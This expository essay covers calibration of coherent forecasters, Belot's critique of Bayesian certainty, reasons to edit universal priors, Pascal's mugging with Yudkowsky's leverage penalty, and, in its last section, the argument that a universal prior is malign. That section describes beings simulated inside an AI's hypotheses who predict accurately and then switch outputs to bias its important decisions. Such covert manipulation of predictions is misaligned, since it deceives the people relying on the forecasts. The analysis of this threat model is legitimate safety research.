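Calibration seems to offer a neutral test. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match observed frequencies, so it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who updates by conditioning must be certain of passing this test in the long run.

Each day, the forecaster gives a probability to an event whose outcome will be known the next day. Someone picks a test set of days, using any rule that decides whether to include a day from only what was known the day before. Let p be the proportion of test days on which the event occurred and π the average forecast for those days. If the test set is infinite, then p − π goes to zero with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own prior.

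The proof uses the error on each test day, which is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) minus the forecast. Given what the forecaster knew the day before, the expected error is zero, because the forecast is the expected value of the outcome. Dividing the nth error by n gives a term with variance at most 1/(4n²), so the variance of the sum of these terms never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. With probability 1, such a sum converges to a finite value, and when it does, the average of the errors must go to zero.

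The proof doesn't depend on the particular probabilities the prior assigns. Once the universal prior is made a true measure, for instance by normalization, the theorem applies equally to it and to any edited version. Someone who adopts the edited prior will be just as certain of being calibrated as someone who keeps the original, so that certainty is no evidence that the edit was good.

Suppose S is deleted from the toy mixture and the data follow S. After the first 1, the edited mixture gives each further 1 a probability of 1/2, but every further bit is a 1, so the mixture is badly miscalibrated. The edited prior gives this failure a probability of zero, while the original prior gives it 1/15. As with merging, someone who still believes the original prior must give the edited one a chance of at least 1 − w of being calibrated.

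Dominance turns this subjective certainty into a guarantee. If the edited prior dominates a source μ, any event with probability zero under the edited prior also has probability zero under μ. The edited prior gives miscalibration probability zero, so if μ generates the data, the forecasts will be calibrated with probability 1 for each test set that Dawid allows. A reweighted universal prior keeps this guarantee for all computable sources, however lopsided the new weights are, but the guarantee does not bound how long calibration will take.

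Simple calibration tests are also easy to pass. If the alternating hypothesis is deleted from the toy mixture and the data are 010101…, only F, the fair coin, is left after two bits, and it gives each later bit a probability of 1/2. Half of the bits are ones, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated to an editor who checks only the overall frequencies, even though the mixture loses a full bit at every step. Testing only the bits that follow a 0 reveals the failure, because all of those bits are ones.

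### When the forecasts fail anyway

Suppose a forecaster's 30% forecasts come true only 20% of the time. Dawid points out that if each forecast already took the whole record into account, the forecaster cannot coherently switch to saying 20% from then on, because their probability for tomorrow, given everything so far, cannot be both 30% and 20%.

Dawid found the result disturbing. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible forecaster would rule out being so, yet a coherent one must give it a probability of zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. Dawid advised treating one's own prior like statistical software, using it while it works and changing it when it plainly does not. He admitted that this process is incoherent and does not guarantee better forecasts.

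Kadane was less troubled, because no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite long run, and a complete prior already specifies how to respond to every possible run. If the response now looks wrong, the forecaster must have written down the wrong prior. This describes an ideal reasoner fairly, but Kadane grants that no human could write down such a prior, so Dawid's advice is more useful to real forecasters. A prior that could correct its own calibration and remain coherent would have settled the matter. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does.

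### Belot's criticism

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, the philosopher Belot (2013) used this certainty to criticize Bayesianism as a whole. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Suppose the bits of a sequence arrive one by one, and we want to know whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. No finite amount of data can settle this. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever data has already arrived, some further data would put the probability of "periodic" at one half or more, and other further data would put it below one half.

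For example, a prior could give 0.99 of its weight to a fair coin, 0.009 to endless zeros, and spread the remaining 0.001 over all the other periodic sequences. After seven zeros, the probability of "periodic" passes one half. If the eighth bit is 1, it eliminates endless zeros, and the probability drops to about 0.2 at most. One can then continue with a periodic sequence that starts with those eight bits until the probability is above one half again, break the pattern, and repeat this forever. On the resulting sequence, the probability of "periodic" never settles near 0 or 1.

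Such sequences are typical in a topological sense, which Belot explains with a game. Two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence, and the second player can make the prior flip back and forth forever, whatever the first player does. But the prior gives all such sequences together a probability of zero. Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain of success even on a problem designed to make them fail, and that a reasonable person should be allowed some doubt.

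Calibration has the same problem. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), also by Belot, proves that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on a typical sequence. The second player only has to keep choosing the bit the forecasting system gives the lower probability, as in Putnam's diagonal argument.

Editing the prior does not get rid of these failures. A prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip always gives probability zero to the sequence being periodic, so it is wrong only about the countably many periodic sequences. Belot shows that moving an arbitrarily small share of its weight to those sequences corrects all of these errors. But the new prior is open-minded, so it fails on typical sequences, including many that the old prior got right.

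This trade seems favorable when measured by log loss. The new prior in the example gives every string at least 0.99 times the probability that the fair coin gives it. It can therefore lose at most 0.015 bits more than the coin on any data, and on a periodic sequence its advantage over the coin grows without limit. The new prior fails on a question about the whole infinite sequence, which next-bit forecasts do not need to answer. Belot's result on calibration does concern the next bit, but the universal prior still keeps its regret bound, so no computable predictor beats its total log loss by more than a constant.

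Several replies dispute the charge of arrogance. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) argue against the idea that a modest person's probabilities should respect what is topologically typical. By that standard, even an ordinary fair-coin model is immodest, because it gives probability 1 to the sequences in which half of the bits are ones in the long run, and these form a topologically small set. A stricter version of the standard would demand certainty that the proportion of ones swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, and such certainty is itself immodest. They would instead judge modesty by whether people with different priors can reach agreement from shared evidence.

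Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot's argument requires much less than this, only that doubt about one's own success be permissible at least sometimes, and that Bayesianism never permits such doubt. This reading seems right, and the objection to the topological standard does not apply to it.

Nielsen and Stewart favour the reply in Elga's *Bayesian humility* (2015). The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, which says that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti rejected this requirement because it forbids a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Without countable additivity, a Bayesian can give a positive probability to never finding the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes how such beliefs can go wrong, including cases where the probability of a false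 hypothesis approaches certainty. Elga's reply also helps little in editing a universal prior, since a weighted sum of countably additive hypotheses is countably additive too.

### Three reasons for an edit

Belot's argument applies to every countably additive prior, so it doesn't help distinguish good edits from bad ones. The reason for an edit is a better basis for judging it.

**Evidence left out of the prior.** Someone may know things that never appear in the data stream. For example, they may have examined the coin-tossing machine and found something four times as probable under the other hypotheses as under S. They should then divide the weight of S by four, which is ordinary conditioning. Someone who held the original prior and saw the same evidence would be certain that the new forecasts will be calibrated. This justifies deleting hypotheses only if the evidence would be impossible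 under them. The evidence must also not reappear in the data stream as if it were new, or it will be counted twice.

Someone might reweight the prior without new evidence because they now believe the original weights were wrong. Subjective Bayesians allow this. Any reweighting that leaves the prior universal also keeps it calibrated in the long run, so long-run calibration cannot show that the new weights are better than the old ones.

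What such a belief rarely supports is a deletion. Suppose someone is 90% sure that A should go and 10% sure that the original prior was right. The prior that expresses this is the average

0.9·ξ′ + 0.1·ξ,

where ξ′ is the prior without A. In this average A keeps a tenth of its old weight. Total log loss can rise by at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, whereas with a full deletion there may be no limit. Since deleting a small A can save almost nothing in any case, even a little doubt about the edit is a reason to reweight instead.

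A designer might edit a prior because they dislike the actions it leads to. Suppose that a 1 after ten zeros would cost an agent 100 units, and insurance against it costs 5. Under the original toy mixture, the probability of a 1 is 0.111, so the expected loss is 11.1 units and the agent buys the insurance. If the designer thinks this is wasteful and deletes S, the probability drops to 0.00012 and the expected loss to about 0.01 units, so the agent stops buying.

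The designer has learned nothing about the next bit. If they still believe the original prior, they have given the agent forecasts they consider wrong. Every other decision that depends on the same forecast also changes. If the 1 comes, the agent will give the next 1 a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9995. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is an extreme case, because it controls an agent by making it expect a hell that nobody else has any reason to believe in.

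In principle, an agent can always act as if a hypothesis had been deleted without changing its forecasts. Since an agent ranks policies by their average value over the hypotheses, setting the weight of S to zero gives the same ranking as keeping the weight and assigning zero value to every outcome under S. The rankings still match after new data, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the weights. So an agent could still give the 1 a probability of 0.111 while acting as if S had been deleted.

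Writing the edit this way also shows its flaw: after the 1 arrives, the agent is 99.9% sure of S but indifferent to everything that happens if S is true. It therefore bets on later bits as though they were coin flips, which hardly any designer wants. If the designer thinks the agent gives too much weight to losing 100 units, the designer should lower the value assigned to that loss. With any value below 45 units, the agent declines the insurance and still forecasts later bits as well as before.

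If an agent gives too much attention to remote possibilities, the fix should be to its decision rule, not its prior. The rule might ignore any hypothesis until its weight passes one in a thousand. This leaves the agent's forecasts unchanged, and the hypothesis returns to consideration once the data support it. The rule has a flaw, because splitting one hypothesis into many small ones would push them all below the threshold, and a universal prior has no unique way of dividing its weight. But this flaw affects only the agent's choices, not its beliefs.

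It can be hard to tell whether an edit reflects a belief or a preference. For example, someone might penalize hypotheses under which one agent has vast influence because they think such influence is rare, or because they dislike acting on those hypotheses. Only the first would be a reason to change the prior.

### Adding hypotheses later

The universal prior already covers every computable hypothesis, but anyone working with a shorter list may want to add to it later. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, because a hypothesis left out of the prior keeps a weight of zero forever. In 1970 Shimony suggested that inference should start from the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed, together with a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of them is true. New proposals would take their weight from the catch-all.

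Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea in 2016 under the name "open-minded Bayesianism". As Sterkenburg and de Heide describe it, the proposal has several versions. In the vocal version, the catch-all has a prior and a likelihood, but both are symbols without numerical values, which makes the results hard to interpret. The silent version drops the catch-all and calculates everything on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. A new hypothesis can then receive any share p of the current weight, which multiplies the others' weights by 1 − p. In the hybrid version, the catch-all is a reserve of prior weight. A new hypothesis takes its prior from this reserve, and Bayes' rule then updates it on the data so far, as if it had been there from the start.

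Sterkenburg and de Heide show that once the true hypothesis joins the list, the forecasts will converge to the true probabilities if only a limited number of further hypotheses ever arrive. Otherwise, both the silent and the hybrid versions can fail to converge.

The silent version fails in the following example. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.9, and the list includes this hypothesis. Someone repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis that the next toss is certain to be 0, and gives it a fifth of the weight. Each time, the forecast probability of a 0 is at least 0.2, when it should be 0.1.

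The hybrid version limits the total prior weight of newcomers, but a hypothesis that someone has fitted to the data can dominate the forecast even with a small prior. Suppose the coin is fair, half of the prior weight is held in reserve, and each newcomer receives half of the remaining reserve. Every newcomer gives probability 1 to all the tosses so far, predicts one side with probability 0.9 on the next toss, and treats later tosses as fair. The tenth newcomer has a prior of only 1/2,048. But if 15 tosses have passed since the ninth arrived, every other hypothesis has given those tosses a probability of less than 1/16,000. The tenth therefore starts with about 90% of the weight, and the forecast for its favoured side is above 0.8. If the gaps between arrivals are long enough, newcomers can keep distorting the forecast in this way for ever.

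Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to keep the reserve but treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so it gains no weight from fitting data already seen. Its starting weight equals its prior, so the tenth new hypothesis starts with about 0.05% instead of 90%. They prove that, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the forecasts for the next bit converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, however many false hypotheses follow. Whether forecasts of the whole future also converge is an open question.

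This lets the editor of a prior undo a deletion. Suppose S is missing from the toy mixture, and the data are ten zeros and then ones. After ten ones, the total log loss is 22.8 bits and rising by one bit per step. If S is now added back as a new hypothesis with a sixteenth of the weight, the rest of the sequence adds at most 4 bits to the loss. If S is added back with its original prior weight and full credit for predicting the past data, the rest adds almost nothing.

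Giving a hypothesis full credit for predicting past data is risky if someone invented it after seeing those data. The deleted hypothesis S was on the list before the data arrived, so nobody fitted it to them. An editor who keeps a dated record of the deleted hypotheses and their weights can therefore restore them with full credit. Forecasts from then on are the same as if the deletion had never happened, but restoring the hypotheses doesn't recover the bits already lost or undo anything an agent did in the meantime.

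## Lowering the prior of hypotheses that give one agent vast influence

The best-known proposal to change a prior because of the decisions it leads to comes from a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and decision theory, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, using powers from outside the computer simulation in which we supposedly live. The arrows are a notation for extremely large numbers. The story is almost certainly false, but an agent that multiplies probabilities by payoffs will pay, because the expected number of deaths is enormous even at the story's tiny probability.

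### Why payoffs outgrow the weights

One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it. A short program can compute any of these numbers by repeatedly applying a simple rule. Adding an arrow makes the program only a few bits longer, so its weight falls by a small factor while the payoff becomes vastly larger.

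Suppose the stranger's whole story takes 500 bits to describe, which gives it a weight of about 3 × 10^(−151). If he offers to save a googol (10^100) lives, the expected number saved is about 3 × 10^(−51), and the agent can ignore him. If he offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), the description is hardly any longer, but the expected number saved has about a googol digits. The story would have to take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits to describe for its complexity alone to offset the number of lives offered.

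A reward that is large only in the ordinary sense is not enough to create the problem. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) has the philosopher Pascal hand over his wallet for a promised finite reward, which Yudkowsky gives as a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness. Yudkowsky replies that he would happily assign a probability below one in a quintillion to a random person's claim to such powers.

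Some people answer that the stranger might just as well do the opposite of what he promises, so the good and bad outcomes cancel. Yudkowsky points out that they would have to cancel exactly. If saving a googolplex people is even one part in a trillion more probable than killing them, the difference determines what the agent does.

This problem does not arise in prediction, where a forecast is always between 0 and 1 and no hypothesis can contribute more than its own weight. It does not arise for AIXI either, because total discounted reward is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any utility that is a continuous function of the history, and such a function is always bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step.

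### De Blanc's theorem

The problem extends beyond the case of the implausible stranger. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that submits whole numbers to an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs. Every computable function that fits the results is a hypothesis with positive probability, and a program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the function's code number. The agent's utility depends on the output and is at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded computable function. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the sum defining the expected utility of any new input does not converge.

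The proof uses a function B, similar to the busy beaver function. B(j) is the largest output that any of the first j programs gives on the new input, ignoring programs that never halt. B is not computable, and it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. De Blanc builds a hypothesis from each program that halts. The hypothesis agrees with all the known data and then produces an outcome worth at least as much as the program's output. The lower bounds on these hypotheses' probabilities are computable, so they cannot always shrink as fast as B grows. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many hypotheses, so the sum of these products cannot converge.

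De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If a program could find a way past any proposed upper limit on utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program could also find a way past any proposed lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself.

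The theorem applies to every universal prior, so no reweighting that leaves the prior universal can make these sums converge. It applies because the weights are positive and lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate any weight from below until the estimate is positive, then use that estimate as the lower bound.

### Dividing by the number of people affected

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another kind of edit in a comment on the 2007 post (quoted in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*). He proposed that what a random person claims to be able to do should have little correlation with situations in which many people get hurt. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) develops this into a "leverage penalty", which divides a hypothesis's prior probability by roughly N, the number of people whose fate the agent would control if the hypothesis were true.

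The reason for the lower prior is a counting argument. Suppose each person's fate depends on at most ten decisions, and at most ten people share responsibility for each decision. Then each person's fate depends on at most 100 people. In a population of N, there are at most 100·N such dependencies, and anyone who controls the fate of all N people accounts for N of them. So at most 100 people can control everyone's fate, and a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them.

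The table applies the penalty to the 500-bit story, leaving out the factor of 100.

| People affected (N) | Bits added by the penalty | Expected lives saved, without the penalty | Expected lives saved, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 20 | 3 × 10^(−145) | 3 × 10^(−151) |
| 10^80 | 266 | 3 × 10^(−71) | 3 × 10^(−151) |
| A googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 | A number with about 10^100 digits | 3 × 10^(−151) |

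The size of the promise no longer matters, but the agent still needs the ordinary penalty for complexity. If an offer to save N people had probability 1/N for every N, each offer would be worth one expected life, and the sum over all offers would be infinite. With penalties for both influence and complexity, each hypothesis contributes at most its original weight, and these weights add up to at most one.

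A commenter on the post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that unbounded utility is tolerable if extreme outcomes are improbable enough. Priors that meet this condition can remain well behaved after conditioning on data or mixing finitely many of them, but a universal prior mixes infinitely many hypotheses.

For moderate N, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky estimates that the future of the reachable universe is worth about 10^80 centuries of life, and about 10^11 humans have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of the few who decide that future at around 10^(−68), which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room can provide that much evidence if hardly anyone except early humans on Earth has such an experience.

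This also answers the objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that a 1/N prior makes it absurdly improbable that people today can do anything about global warming, which will affect billions or trillions of people. Overcoming a prior of one in a trillion takes only about 40 bits of evidence, and our observations that we live in this century and burn fuel easily provide that much.

### When no evidence is enough

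Evidence cannot realistically overcome the penalty for a googolplex. Yudkowsky imagines a person who receives a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, where every bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. Each bit can then favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10^12, and the whole century by at most about 10^(4 × 10^16). Yudkowsky allows a much larger factor, 10^(10^26). Neither factor would noticeably change a prior of 10^(−10^100).

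In the post, the stranger tears open the sky to reveal himself at a keyboard in another universe. The person he has approached accepts that the stranger may have extraordinary powers but remains certain that he will not save a googolplex people. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could number a googolplex, and that people alive now could prevent them from existing. So the same person has to reject the equations. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this a "Pascal's Muggle".

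The first of his two replies is that the agent can act sensibly while still disbelieving the stranger. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times as probable if the stranger is honest as if he is lying. The probability that his promise is true then rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, and since the promise concerns N lives, paying five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation. The agent therefore responds to the evidence in proportion to its strength, whatever N is.

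That calculation leaves out the complexity penalty, which Yudkowsky says the prior also needs. If the agent has even a one-in-a-billion chance of hallucinating the torn sky, seeing it raises the odds of the story by a factor of at most a billion. For a 500-bit story, the expected number of lives saved is then at most about 3 × 10^(−142), so the agent still refuses.

Even when the agent pays, its beliefs are odd. Suppose the stranger adds that, if his promise is true, a sealed box contains a diamond. The agent has paid five dollars because of the promise, but it won't bet a cent on the diamond at any ordinary odds. Yudkowsky himself finds the reasoning "a bit suspicious".

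Yudkowsky also replies that someone who sees strong evidence for an absurdly improbable claim should question the prior instead of mechanically updating it. He compares this to giving a mathematical theorem a probability of 50%, then moving to 90% after seeing a lemma that nearly proves it. People with limited computing power have not worked out everything their beliefs imply, so such corrections are reasonable even though they are incoherent. But he insists that the person must actually see the evidence, not just imagine it.

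This excuse works only for an agent that has never considered the torn sky. Suppose an agent gives seeing the sky open a probability of 10^(−12), and knows that it would then give the promise a probability of 1/1,000. Coherence requires it to give the promise a probability of at least 10^(−15) before seeing anything. Multiplying that probability by a googolplex brings back the original problem, so the agent has to give up either the penalty or its plan to reconsider. Yudkowsky admits that the plan is underspecified and calls the whole problem "wide-open".

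### Is the penalty more than a patch?

The counting argument is strong. If a benefactor will choose one of eight billion people at random, dividing the probability of being chosen by eight billion is not ad hoc. A similar division can occur in a universal prior without any edit. A program that predicts one person's observations by simulating a world must also specify where in that world the person is. Picking out a typical person among N takes about log₂ N bits, which divides the program's weight by about N.

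But the universal prior gives more weight to places with short descriptions, and someone with unique influence may have a shorter description than a typical person. "The one the stranger approaches" may take 50 bits to specify, even in a world of a googolplex people. To get a penalty of 1/N in a world of N people, one has to assume that the agent is equally likely to be any of them. Yudkowsky describes a multiverse where this would be true, in which each program's share of reality depends on its length and is split equally among all the parts of its world. He says he is confused about what such a share would be.

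The count also depends on what the agent values. If an agent wants paperclips and the stranger offers N of them, there need not be N people the agent could have been. Yudkowsky suggests replacing people in the count with points in a network of causes and effects, where a random point is unlikely to have a unique effect on N others.

Infinite populations cause a further difficulty, since everyone in them can have vast influence. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and person n decides the fate of everyone from n·N to n·N + N − 1, then each person decides the fate of N people, but no one's fate depends on more than one person. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to finite networks and suspects that infinity itself causes the problem.

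*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a separate reason to divide by N rather than by another function of N. If the probability fell faster than the reward grew, an agent might refuse to pay 20 dollars for one large reward but agree to pay a penny 2,000 times for small rewards that add up to the same amount. Dividing by N avoids this inconsistency.

Counting therefore justifies the penalty only when combined with a substantive belief about where in the world one is likely to be. Someone who holds that belief has a reason to edit the prior. But adopting the penalty only to avoid paying the stranger means changing beliefs to suit a preference, and that kind of edit damages an agent's other decisions.

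Yudkowsky had considered a different edit in 2007: penalizing programs that need a lot of time or memory. Speed priors do this, so they lower the prior of programs that simulate N people before printing the agent's observations. But they penalize large worlds even if the agent has no special influence in them. Yudkowsky asked whether we should then believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because that takes less computation.

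### Leaving the prior alone

De Blanc considers bounded utility the simplest solution because it guarantees that expected utility converges. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that many decision theorists consider unbounded utility irrational because it can lead to infinite expectations. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025) adds that anyone can take money from an agent that gives in to muggings, and that bounding the agent's utility protects it.

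For example, let the value of saving n lives be n/(n + 10^12). Saving a googolplex lives is then worth just under 1, about twice as much as saving a trillion. With a weight of 3 × 10^(−151), the stranger's offer is worth less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a single life.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an agent might reach its limit and have no reason to do anything more. The limit is also hard to choose, because a high one still allows some muggings and a low one may leave the agent's task unfinished. Under the formula above, the agent never loses all motivation, since saving another life always has some value, but it becomes very cautious with large numbers. Saving 10^14 lives is worth 0.9901 and saving 10^15 is worth 0.9990, so the agent would rather save 10^14 for certain than have a 99% chance of saving ten times as many. People who think every life counts equally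 will find this hard to accept.

*Evaluating the Infinite* describes a way to keep utility unbounded by using a number system that contains infinite numbers of different sizes. The system gives a precise infinite value to the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2^n with probability 2^(−n) for every positive whole number n. This lets an agent compare some infinite prospects, but it gives the agent no reason to discount the unlikely outcomes that make them infinite.

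Others would change the decision rule. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests ignoring probabilities below some threshold, on the grounds that they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects with the example of someone who ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. They are offered a game in which they roll a 20-sided die, win a penny on 1 to 19, and lose everything they own on 20. Because they ignore the chance of a 20, they keep playing, and after 14 rolls they have probably lost everything. The same argument works against any threshold, but with a threshold of 10^(−20) the game would usually have to last something like 10^20 rounds. The objection therefore shows that the rule is not ideal, but not that it would do much harm in practice.

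Mowshowitz (2017), in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and argues that the agent should choose a general policy, considering how other people will respond to it. A policy of paying for unsupported promises attracts liars. Once the sky has opened, the stranger has plainly spent more than five dollars' worth of effort, so he has nothing to gain by lying to get five dollars, and Mowshowitz would pay.

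This explains ordinary refusals well. But a commenter objects that without the penalty, even a tiny probability that the stranger is honest outweighs all the harm that liars could do. Mowshowitz answers that one's policy also affects what similar agents do in the other worlds at stake. De Blanc's 2009 theorem is a problem for this answer because it already concerns the expected utility of whole policies. Where its assumptions hold, choosing between policies instead of single actions doesn't make the expected utilities converge.

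### Does the penalized prior still dominate the original?

Suppose that utility is never negative and depends only on the agent's percepts. If the penalized prior ξ′ dominated the original prior ξ with constant c, then for any policy

expected utility under ξ′ ≥ c × expected utility under ξ.

If the expected utility under ξ is infinite and ξ′ dominates ξ, then the expected utility under ξ′ is infinite too. A penalty that makes it finite therefore prevents ξ′ from dominating ξ.

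The edited prior ξ′ can still learn any single hypothesis with a finite N, with at most log₂ N extra bits of log loss. But the penalty must also apply to the universal priors that are themselves on the list of hypotheses. If one of them kept a positive weight, ξ′ would dominate everything that ξ dominates, and expected utility would again be infinite.

The answer can be different if the agent can't observe the people at stake. For every hypothesis on which the stranger saves N people in another universe, there may be a twin on which the agent sees the same things but the stranger saves nobody. The penalty does not lower the twins' prior, so if describing a twin never takes more than k extra bits, ξ′ gives every series of percepts at least 2^(−k) times its original probability. ξ′ then dominates ξ, and its total log loss is at most k bits higher than ξ's.

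Such an agent could use the new equations for dark energy to forecast every telescope reading and still be sure that something will prevent the googolplex descendants from existing. Both twins predict the same percepts, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. The penalty fixed that ratio before any data arrived, and the agent's choice about the five dollars depends on it.

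## Editing the prior to keep out manipulative hypotheses

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, described how beings inside an agent's hypotheses might influence the agent. Some short programs simulate whole worlds, and some of those worlds may contain intelligent beings. If the beings realise that someone elsewhere makes decisions with the universal prior, they could try to change the forecasts by controlling their program's output. Christiano thought such programs probably hold most of the weight whenever an important decision is at stake. Writers on the subject call a prior with this flaw "malign", and they have proposed several edits to remove the flaw.

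### From a short program to a biased forecast

Suppose someone feeds a camera's data to the universal prior and uses its predictions of the next bits to make an important decision. The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and outputs the camera's data. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops Christiano's argument that a different program could compete with it.

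The universal prior does not penalize long running times, so a short program can simulate a universe for billions of years. The universe's rules can be simple too. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction that says which cell to read and how often. Xu's total estimate is roughly 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the least certain of these guesses, because nobody knows whether one that small can produce life.

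The beings also need a motive, which could be to gain influence over resources in other universes. Over time, beings with goals tend to gain control of their surroundings. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that events at an easily described place in their world contribute to the universal prior. Controlling that place could give them this influence.

The beings must first predict well to use this influence. They study civilizations that use the universal prior and output the data one of those civilizations would see, switching to different data only when an important decision comes up. Until then, their program gains weight like any other accurate hypothesis. Xu argues that this program doesn't have to be longer than one that never switches, because the beings work out the plan themselves and the program doesn't have to contain it.

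### Comparing the program lengths

Only the difference between the two programs' lengths matters, because both have to account for the same data. So 16 bytes can matter even though Xu estimates that the data behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information.

The intended program must specify our universe and then the camera's position in it. The simulators' program specifies their own world and the place where it reads its output. The simulators must then pick our universe and our camera from everything they could imitate. If they pick at random, a choice with probability 2^(−k) lowers the program's weight as much as k extra bits of length would. Their advantage is that they consider only places where someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, a restriction that Christiano calls the "anthropic update". So

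simulators' lead = bits saved by this restriction − bits that specify their world and output.

The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^83 litres, so it takes about 278 bits to single out one litre if none has a shorter description. If a billion of those litres contain a suitable user, it takes only 30 bits to single out one of them. Let L be the number of bits that specify our universe's laws and starting conditions.

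| Bits needed for | Intended program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' world and output | 0 | 128 |
| Our laws and starting conditions | L | L |
| The camera's position | 278 | 30 |
| Total | L + 278 | L + 158 |

The simulators have a 120-bit advantage here, which gives them about 10^36 times as much weight. Other guesses reverse the result. Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given group of simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these restrictions save 30 to 40 bits, far less than the 128 bits for the simulators' world. The rest of the saving has to come from the camera's position, but the camera may also have a short description.

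The comparison also depends on the universal machine. If μ is the intended hypothesis and ξ is any universal prior, then ½ξ + ½μ is also universal and gives the simulators less initial weight than μ. So the argument can apply only to some universal priors, presumably including those built on ordinary programming languages.

### Can the simulators collect those bits?

In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Oxford, disputed the saving. He argued that a program could apply the anthropic update directly, by restricting itself to data that people use for important decisions, and save the same bits without simulating any beings who might later deceive the user. Christiano thinks that a description of the universal prior, written in the prior's own programming language, would be much longer than a description of the simplest world with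 life in it. Cohen answers that the simulators face a similar overhead. The dispute depends on which description is shorter, and nobody has measured either one.

Cohen also argues that the simulators could not control their output, because they never see the tape it goes to. A machine with ten internal states that reads one bit from each of three tapes has 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no observation inside the simulated world can reduce.

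Christiano replies that the simulators only have to guess right more often than a random output rule happens to read a particular camera. In a Game of Life universe, data on an old hard drive would be a moving pattern of cells that takes a long program to decode, but a civilization that understood its physics could write large, simple signals in many places. This seems a good answer because the intended program faces the same uncertainty about output rules, but it supports only a relative advantage for the simulators.

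Beings simulated by a hypothesis might not want to manipulate its predictions. Cohen points out that if they think their world keeps running only because its output has matched someone's data, they have a strong reason to change nothing, since a deliberate error could end the simulation. Christiano says that a civilization could make the attempt with a probability of 1%, which gives its program a penalty of only about 7 bits. Groups of simulators might also want opposite things and cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that the simplest world may have most of the weight, and that a hundred equal groups could each act with a probability of 1%.

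The simulators' reasoning also takes computing power they could use for something else, even though the prior does not penalize long running times. Xu thinks they might accept this because one investigation could give them influence in many universes. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The universal prior is not computable, so beings inside a program can neither compute it nor simulate anyone who does. They might still understand someone who uses the exact prior well enough to influence that person, since predicting a decision can take less work than making it. But nobody in a computable world can use the exact prior, so their targets there would be people who use approximations. Each program in an approximation has less computing power than the approximation as a whole, and the simulators'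 reasoning would have to fit within that smaller amount.

### What the regret bound allows

Dominance limits how often the simulators can succeed. Suppose the intended program predicts the data with certainty and has a weight of 2^(−1,000). The mixture's total log loss is then at most 1,000 bits. Each time the mixture gives the true next bit a probability of 1% or less, it adds at least 6.6 bits to that loss, so this can happen at most 150 times, no matter how long the data is.

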